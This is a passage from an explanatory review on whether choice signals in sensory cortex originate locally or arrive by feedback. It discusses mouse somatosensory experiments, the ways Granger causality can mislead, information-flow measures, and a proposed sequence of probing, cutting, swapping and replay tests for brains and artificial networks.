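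Minamisawa and colleagues came closer to cutting the feedback from S2 by suppressing neurons in S2's middle layer, many of which send axons to S1, while recording from S1. The suppression was weak, and only 14 of 86 neurons in that layer responded significantly less to whisker movements. Even so, 37 of 398 neurons in S1 changed in how well they distinguished horizontal from vertical movements, and 34 of those distinguished them less well. Feedback from S2 thus sharpens information that S1 also gets from the thalamus, much as feedback in the amplifying network strengthens a signal that entered upstream.

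However, the light also reduced activity in other layers of S2, so the experiment did not isolate a single pathway. The mice were awake but had no task, so there was no choice to decode, and it remains unknown whether the choice signal in S1 would persist without input from S2. *Transthalamic pathway crucial for perception* reports that, besides its direct axons, S1 also influences S2 through POm, and that S2 needs this route to represent a touch correctly.

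In *Somatosensory cortex shapes perceptual decision bias via the superior colliculus*, Nam, Shin and colleagues (2026) silenced S1 and tested whether a mouse's choice could still be decoded from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives sensory signals and helps to direct movement. When S1 was working normally, a decoder's accuracy at predicting whether a mouse would report a touch was 77.5% from S1 and 79.5% from the colliculus. When S1 was silenced, the choice could still be decoded from the colliculus, but decoding from S1 fell to chance.

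The fall in S1 is weak evidence about where the choice comes from, because the light had removed about 93% of the area's baseline firing, leaving almost nothing to decode. The result in the colliculus is more informative, since a choice signal that survives there can't depend entirely on the silenced part of S1. Silencing the colliculus and decoding the choice from an intact S1 would test whether the signal in S1 depends on the colliculus.

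The experiment also suggests that a mouse can perform worse after an area is silenced for reasons unrelated to what a probe decodes there. Silencing S1 on the side that processes the whisker made mice report fewer touches, but silencing it on the other side made them report more, even when nothing had touched them. Both effects disappeared in mice with a damaged colliculus. Nam and colleagues conclude that silencing S1 changed the animals' bias by disturbing the colliculus, rather than by depriving them of information about the touch.

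### Choice and expectation across the brain

Choice signals also appear outside the touch system. In *Distributed context-dependent choice information in mouse posterior cortex*, Orlandi, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2023) imaged ten areas at the back of the cortex, including V1, in seven mice. Each mouse saw two striped patterns and turned a wheel to centre the one whose orientation was closer to a learned target. Activity in these areas began to distinguish left from right turns about 300 milliseconds before the wheel moved, and did so best shortly after it moved.

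Several earlier studies of mice doing visual tasks found no significant choice information in the same part of the cortex. Orlandi and colleagues used a harder task and an analysis that can detect patterns spread thinly over many neurons, so a failure to decode a choice may depend on the task or the analysis. Their recordings show that the signal is widespread before the movement, but not whether each area computes it or receives it, and 300 milliseconds is ample time for feedback.

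Meshulam and colleagues' map of the whole mouse brain covers many more regions. Information about the picture appeared first in the visual areas, then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also encoded the choice. The International Brain Laboratory, the collaboration of research groups that produced the map, also used the task to study expectation. The picture appeared on one side 80% of the time for a stretch of trials, and then the favoured side switched without warning. In a second paper in 2025, the laboratory reported decoding the mice's expectation of the side from between a fifth and a third of the regions it examined, including V1 and the part of the thalamus that sends it visual input.

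An expectation about the next picture can't come from that picture, so it must depend on some memory of earlier trials. The laboratory considers the wide spread of the signal consistent with loops between areas, but decoding alone can't rule out that each area keeps its own trace of past trials. The expectation is also a bias that exists before the stimulus appears, so it could make V1 activity predict the choice even if no decision signal returned to V1.

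Decoding maps are more useful when compared with silencing maps. One study made this comparison in mice that turned a wheel to choose between two pictures. Activity related to starting a movement appeared all over the upper surface of the cortex, most strongly in the primary motor cortex and S1. Only a few frontal neurons had activity that predicted which way a mouse would turn, independently of the pictures. Only silencing visual or frontal areas changed the mice's choices, so the strong movement signals in S1 were not necessary for choosing.

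S1 matters more when the decision is about touch. In *Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III*, Gardères, Le Gal and colleagues (2024) trained mice to compare vibrations on two neighbouring whiskers. Silencing the small column of S1 that represents one whisker shifted the mice's choices in the predicted direction. This confirms that the mice use the touch information in S1, but it doesn't show that they use S1's choice signal.

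### How a decision can return through the body

A decision can also reach sensory cortex from outside the brain. Suppose a mouse decides to lick and moves its whiskers slightly as it gets ready. The receptors register the movement, and S1 receives it through the thalamus:

decision → muscles → whiskers → receptors → thalamus → S1

A probe on S1 would then predict the lick even with the connection from S2 cut.

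Detection tasks are especially open to this problem because the mouse licks for one choice and does nothing for the other, so any difference between hits and misses is also a difference between trials with and without a lick. In Yang and colleagues' recordings, the vibrating whisker's receptors did not predict the choice, as they should have if movement of that whisker had carried the decision back. The mouse could still have moved other parts of its face. Kwon and colleagues used high-speed video to select trials with almost no movement of the whiskers or tongue, and S1 still responded more on hits.

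Gauld, Packer and colleagues (2024) had a harder time ruling out movement in *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited*. Their mice felt vibrations on both sides of the face and licked to the left or right to report which was stronger. In the version with imaging, the mice had to wait a second before answering. The activity of about 7% of neurons in the upper layers of S1 predicted whether a mouse would answer at all. However, video showed that the mice also whisked more before they licked, and the researchers accept that this could explain the neural signal.

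The same neurons did not predict whether a mouse would answer left or right; their choice probability stayed at chance throughout the trial. Whisking did not predict the answer in advance either, although it differed between left and right while the mice were responding. A task with two active answers removes the largest difference in movement between the choices, and in this case the choice signal was also absent.

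*Behaviorally relevant decision coding in primary somatosensory cortex neurons* (Buetfering, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a similar design and reached a different result. Mice identified a texture and, after a cue, licked in one of two directions. Because both answers needed a lick, neurons that responded to licking in either direction would not distinguish them. The cue also separated the time when a mouse could decide from the time when it acted. The researchers found one small group of S1 neurons that signalled the texture regardless of the mouse's choice, and another that signalled the choice regardless of the texture.

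The choice neurons developed their signal as the mice learned the task, and gave no clear signal when a mouse failed to respond. When Buetfering and colleagues stimulated these neurons with light, the mice performed better. The neurons therefore probably help the mice perform the task, although the experiment can't show whether they compute the choice or receive it from elsewhere. A preparatory movement that differs between left and right licks could also contribute to the signal, since the symmetry of the two responses only makes the amount of movement similar.

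The conflict with Gauld and colleagues' results may come from differences between the tasks. Judging a texture may involve S1 in the decision in a way that comparing the strength of two vibrations does not. In a simpler version of Gauld and colleagues' task, without the delay, silencing S1 biased the mice's answers only if it began within 100 milliseconds of the touch, so the mice apparently did not need S1's later activity for that judgement.

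### A 2026 report of decisions in S1

In 2026, Neuroscience News' *Discovery Redefines the Architecture of Thought* presented a newer experiment as evidence that decisions arise much earlier in the brain than researchers had assumed. The press report said that decision signals in S1 showed that the brain relies on feedback loops instead of a one-way hierarchy, and that the frontal cortex helps S1 decide what it is sensing.

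In the abstract of the underlying paper, Armstrong and Vlasov are more cautious. They recorded from S1 while mice navigated a virtual corridor using a single pair of whiskers. As the mice gathered evidence, the varied activity in S1 collapsed into a shared pattern, which then rose gradually, as it would if S1 held a running total of the evidence. Armstrong and Vlasov conclude that S1 "may directly participate" in the decision through feedback loops. An earlier version of the abstract, in *Neural correlates of perceptual decision making in primary somatosensory cortex*, describes a fast stage of about 50 milliseconds followed by a slow one of 200 to 300 milliseconds, just before the mouse carried out its decision.

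Neither abstract mentions recordings from the frontal cortex or any attempt to block feedback. The slow rise fits a decision signal that forms elsewhere and reaches S1 through feedback, but S1's own circuits could also produce it by adding up the evidence. In a task where mice steer by touch, small changes in posture or whisking before a turn could also contribute to the rise.

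## Which tests separate a fed-back signal from a local one

Recordings from S1 alone can't show what causes the slow rise in the mice's activity. Similar doubts remain in most of the other cases, because every kind of test leaves some explanation open. Different tests leave different explanations open, so combining them can rule out explanations that a single test can't. Below, A is the upstream module, B is the downstream module, and y is the variable whose origin is in question.

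### Probing by time step

If probes trained separately for each step can decode y from B at an earlier step than from A, that is evidence that the signal in A came from downstream. However, lateral connections in A, or a third module that feeds both A and B, can produce the same order.

Probing one module at a time can also make a variable seem to originate later than it does. *Defining and Inferring Flows of Information in Neural Circuits* (2020) describes a variable M spread over two brain areas, where one holds M + Z and the other holds only Z, which is unrelated noise. If M is +1 or −1 and Z has a standard deviation of 10, a probe on the first area identifies M on only 54% of trials, and a probe on the second does no better than guessing. A probe on both areas can subtract Z and identify M on every trial. If both areas project to a third that does this subtraction, M will seem to originate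 there, although the third area's inputs together already carried it. The analyst should therefore also train a probe on all of a module's inputs together.

### How Granger causality can point the wrong way

Researchers who can only record from two areas often use statistics to estimate which one drives the other. The best known of these is Granger causality. A signal X Granger-causes a signal Y if X's past improves a prediction of Y that already uses Y's own past. The index from X to Y is a ratio:

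index = variance of the prediction errors without X's past / variance with X's past

An index of 1 means that X's past doesn't improve the prediction. A larger index from B to A than from A to B doesn't prove that y travelled from B to A, because an unrecorded area that drives both modules could produce the same result, as could measurement noise. Venkatesh and Grover (2015), in *Is the direction of greater Granger causal influence…*, showed that the comparison can mislead even without either problem.

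Their example uses a communication scheme that Schalkwijk and Kailath published in 1966. A sender, A, wants to convey a number M to a receiver, B. The channel from A to B is noisy, but in the simplest version the return channel is perfect. A first sends M itself. B forms an estimate from what arrives and sends the estimate back. In every later round, A sends only the error in B's latest estimate, and B uses it to make a correction:

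A's signal in round i = M − B's estimate after round i − 1

B's estimate after round i = B's previous estimate + (A's signal + noise) / i

Here are three rounds with M = 10:

| Round | A sends | Noise | B receives | B's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | −4 | −2 | −6 | 11 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 10 |

B's estimate always equals M plus the average of the noise so far, so over many rounds it approaches M.

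The Granger index from B to A is infinite here, because adding B's past to A's own reduces the error variance in predicting A's next signal to zero. That signal equals A's last signal, plus B's estimate from the round before last, minus B's latest estimate. In round 3 this gives −4 + 14 − 11 = −1, which matches the actual signal. A's own past isn't enough for an exact prediction because it doesn't include the latest noise.

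The index from A to B stays finite because each new estimate contains noise that past signals cannot predict. If M varies much more from trial to trial than the noise does, this index is 1.5 in round 3 and approaches 1 in later rounds. Statistical influence is stronger from B to A, even though M travels from A to B.

Probes could make it even harder to tell where M originated. From round 2 onwards, A's signal is the average noise with its sign reversed, so a probe on that signal can't decode M. B's estimate predicts M better in every round. An analyst who had only the later rounds would find M in B's signals and a strong influence from B to A, and conclude that M originated in B. Recording the first round, or A's memory of M, would correct the mistake. If the roles were reversed, a variable that B sends upstream could look as if it came from A.

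Venkatesh and Grover compare the scheme to twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other player's questions shape every answer. They report that the reversal requires only that the return channel be less noisy than the forward channel, and that it also occurs when M drifts over time.

The index is right about prediction, since B's estimates do determine what A sends next. But its formula doesn't include M, so it can't show which way M travelled. *Defining and Inferring Flows of Information in Neural Circuits* notes that transfer entropy and directed information, two generalisations of Granger causality, fail on the same example. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) separately criticise transfer entropy, using simple examples in which it can overestimate the flow of information or underestimate influence.

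The total information that two signals share doesn't separate forward flow from feedback. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) explains that this total is the sum of the two flows, so it overstates the forward flow whenever there is feedback.

### Tracking a named variable

Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, propose a definition that includes the variable. On the unrolled network, a connection carries information about M at some step if

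I(M; signal on the connection | some set of other signals at the same step) > 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the signal reduces uncertainty about M for someone who already knows the other signals. The set of other signals may be empty, in which case the signal must be informative by itself. In the example, A's signal of −4 is uninformative alone, but together with B's estimate of 14 it determines M exactly. The connection from A to B therefore still carries information about M in round 2.

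They also compare what each module adds to the other's information about M. B's estimates add nothing once all of A's past signals are known. But B's estimates of 14 and 11 aren't enough to work out M until A's next signal of −1 is added. This asymmetry correctly identifies A as the source. The comparison is easy to choose with two modules, but they warn that it takes more care in larger systems.

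The same framework provides a partial check for unrecorded sources. If the recordings at one step together contain information about M that was absent from the recordings at the previous step, something outside the recordings must have supplied it. The check can miss a hidden source that duplicates information already in the recordings.

These methods require the analyst to observe every connection, and every module's memory, at every step. Testing one connection can mean trying every possible set of the others, which becomes impractical beyond about five or six fully connected modules. The definition also assumes that M enters at the start, which isn't true of a choice that depends partly on internal noise. Venkatesh and colleagues note that when M is defined at the output, a module can share information with the output through an earlier common source, even when no path connects them.

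*An Information-Theoretic Quantification of the Content of Communication Between Brain Regions* (Celotto et al., 2023) introduces another measure of how much information about a specific feature passes between two regions, and tests it on simulations and three sets of brain recordings. A flow of information about y from B to A would be better evidence of feedback than a Granger index, although an unrecorded source could still explain it.

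Even a perfect measure of information flow would not show what removing a connection does. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) give two counterexamples in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* In one, a unit holds a great deal of information about a variable but has no effect because all its outgoing weights are zero. In the other, a unit holds no information about the variable but controls whether information about it gets through. Still, in the feedforward networks they trained, removing connections with more flow about a protected attribute, such as race or gender, tended to reduce bias in the output more, so such measures may help in choosing which connections to cut first.

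### What a cut can and cannot show

If cutting the feedback makes y disappear from A but not from B, that supports a downstream origin. Losing y from A is not enough by itself, because the feedback may only have been gating a signal that A already had.

Suppose an upstream unit receives a signal s, either 0 or 1, from the input and a feedback signal w that is always 2. Its output is s + w − 2, with negative values set to zero. With the feedback on, the output equals s. With w set to zero, the output is zero for both values of s, so no probe can recover s from it. Cutting the feedback therefore removes s from the unit's output, even though the feedback carried no information about s.

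Three further measurements would reveal the gate. A probe trained to decode s from the feedback signal would perform at chance, since w is the same on every trial. Fixing w at its average value of 2, instead of zero, would leave s decodable. And if B receives s only through this unit, cutting the feedback would remove s from B too, whereas B in the copying network keeps y after the cut.

Wu and Zhou measured both modules of their motion-decision networks. After they cut the feedback connections, the target modules distinguished the two eye movements less well, and motion strength no longer affected how well they did so. This suggests that the choice formed partly through the feedback loop and was not complete in the target modules before they sent it back.

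Fixing the feedback at its average also helps keep the upstream module within its normal range of activity, but the average can be unnatural too. If the feedback is +1 on half the trials and −1 on the rest, its average of zero never occurs in normal operation. Cutting with both values and comparing the results is safer than relying on either.

The opposite result, in which y survives the cut, supports a local origin only if no other return path remains. If B projects to both A and a third module C, and C projects to A, then cutting the connection from B to A leaves this route open:

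B at step 1 → C at step 2 → A at step 3

With a probe on A, y would not be decodable at step 2 but would be decodable again at step 3. In an artificial network, the analyst can list all such paths from the unrolled diagram. In a brain, some paths may be unknown, and a signal can also travel indirectly through the thalamus or through the body's movements.

### Old probes and new probes

A probe trained on the intact network can fail after the feedback is cut, even though the variable is still decodable. Suppose a unit in A has activity s + 2, where s is the variable, either +1 or −1, and 2 is constant feedback. The old probe outputs +1 when the activity is above 2 and −1 otherwise. After the cut, the activity is +1 or −1, so the old probe always outputs −1 and is right half the time. A new probe trained on the cut network has its threshold at zero and is always right.

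The two probes together distinguish several outcomes:

| Old probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | y is still in A in much the same form |
| Fails | Succeeds | y is still in A, but in a different form |
| Fails | Fails | y is gone from A, or is too weak or too nonlinear for the probe |
| Succeeds | Fails | There were too few trials to train the new probe |

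Readouts can fail across time steps for the same reason. Wang and Reid fitted a Jacobian lens to the final state of the looped language model Ouro, and this lens showed only punctuation in the first three passes. Lenses fitted to the end of each pass showed meaningful content from the second pass onwards. If they had used only the final-state lens, they might have concluded that the model did no meaningful computation until its last pass.

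If y is the network's choice, a cut can also change the labels, as it might in the Sokoban agent. It helps to score the probes against labels from both the intact run and the run with the cut, because A may still hold the choice the intact network would have made.

### Swapping and replay

Swapping keeps the feedback closer to its normal range. If a probe on A then follows the donor trial's value of y instead of the trial's own, the result favours feedback, but it doesn't prove that B computed y first, as the amplifying network illustrated.

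The old probe can also hide a local signal. If A computes y weakly in one unit and receives a strong copy from B in another, the old probe will rely mostly on the copy, and its predictions will follow the donor's y. Training two new probes on the swapped trials solves this, with one predicting the donor's y and the other predicting the trial's own. If both succeed, A holds a local signal as well as a fed-back one. This test works only with independent donors.

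Donor feedback carries information about more than y. If the donor trial had a different stimulus, A may be changing in response to information about that stimulus. Donors should therefore match the original trial in everything except y where possible. A control disturbance of matched size, like the one in Thorat and colleagues' classifier, shows how much damage any feedback change of that size would do.

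Replay measures how much of a change in A comes directly from a perturbation and how much comes through the feedback loop. The experimenter runs a trial and records the feedback from B to A at every step. The experimenter then repeats the trial with the same input, but perturbs some other part of the network and gives A the recording instead of B's live output. Changes in B can then no longer reach A through that connection.

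In the amplifying network, for example, A settles at 2s, with s from the input and s from feedback. If the experimenter halves the input and leaves the loop running, A settles at s. If the experimenter halves the input but replays the original feedback, A holds 0.5s + s = 1.5s. Of the total drop of s, 0.5s is therefore the direct effect of halving the input, and the other 0.5s comes from the loop.

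Replay could resolve the uncertainty about the convolutional layers in Thorat and colleagues' classifier, where lateral and top-down connections both take effect from step 2. Removing the lateral connections in a live run would alter the later layers, and therefore the top-down signal. If the experimenter removed the lateral connections but replayed the original top-down signal, any drop in the probe's score would come only from that removal. Language models allow a simple form of replay, because an experimenter can edit a model's internal states while feeding it a fixed text instead of its own output.

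The recorded feedback comes from a run without the perturbation, so combining the two may create a state that never occurs in the network's normal operation. Small perturbations reduce this risk. Replay in a brain would require recreating the activity of a great many axons with precise timing, so for now it is mainly a method for artificial networks.

### Retraining

If many networks trained without feedback perform the task well but y is never decodable from A, this is some evidence that A needs feedback to represent y. It is weak evidence about the original network, whose upstream weights may be quite different. Decoding y from A after retraining is also ambiguous, because training without the feedback connection may have moved the computation upstream.

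Retraining is better suited to testing whether a task requires feedback. For this test, the new networks should have about as many trainable connections as the old ones, as in one of Wu and Zhou's comparisons, and there should be enough networks to average over different random starting weights.

To help interpret the effect of cutting the feedback, the experimenter can freeze A's weights and retrain only the later modules after the cut. If the network recovers, A still held enough information for the task, but the later modules could not use it in its new form until they were retrained. If the network does not recover, the feedback was probably supplying something that A and the retrained modules could not replace.

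### An order for the tests

The cheaper tests should come first because their results determine how to run and interpret the others.

1. **Unroll the network.** List every path from B at one step to A at a later one, and save each module's activity separately for each step. Wang and Reid warn that a standard recording tool, attached to a layer that runs repeatedly, silently keeps only the last run. All the data would then come from the step at which A has received the most feedback.
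2. **Probe every module, and the feedback signal itself, at every step.** If y is decodable in A before any feedback can have arrived, it did not originate in B on that trial. If y is never decodable from the feedback signal, the feedback may be acting as a gate or carrying y in a form that the probe can't read.
3. **Cut the feedback, once to zero and once to its average.** Measure A and B with old and new probes. The clearest sign of a fed-back signal is that y disappears from A under both cuts and both probes but remains in B.
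4. **Swap the feedback between trials.** Use independent donors, and train new probes for the donor's value and the trial's own. Add replay if A's lateral connections might also contribute.
5. **Retrain without feedback, if there is enough time and computing power.** Probe the new networks as well as measuring their accuracy.

If a network carries its state from one trial to the next, the first two steps require resetting that state, because A may otherwise already contain feedback from earlier trials. For brain recordings, the third step usually means silencing the feedback axons rather than the whole downstream area.

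None of the trained networks or brains has undergone the full sequence of tests. The table lists the main tests for each case and those that would help most to locate the variable's origin.

| Case | Tests done | Tests missing |
|---|---|---|
| Networks built by hand | Probing by step, cutting and swapping, all worked out exactly | None needed, because the equations give the origin |
| Vision network | Probing by layer and step; probing the recurrent signal; swapping with a control; removing one lateral connection | Separating top-down from lateral feedback in the convolutional layers; probing the input after a swap |
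| Motion-decision networks | Measuring selectivity in both modules; cutting; shuffling; retraining, including networks of matched size | Swapping; new probes on whole motion modules for target colour and eye movement |
| Sokoban agent | Probing by layer and over time; editing the plan in single layers; retraining without the last-to-first connection | Cutting that connection and probing layer 1 again; swapping; probing the retrained agents |
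| Looped language models | Probing by layer and pass; replacing states, queries or the returning prompt | Probing early layers after a donor swap; repeating the edits on models that differ only in training |
| Monkey visual cortex | Tracking choice signals over time; recording neurons irrelevant to the task; comparing choice and stimulus patterns | Silencing only the feedback connections and measuring the choice signal that remains |
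| Mouse sensory cortex | Recording at several stages and from feedback axons; silencing whole areas; weakly suppressing S2 neurons outside a task | Silencing the axons from S2 to S1 during a decision, with old and new probes on S1 |
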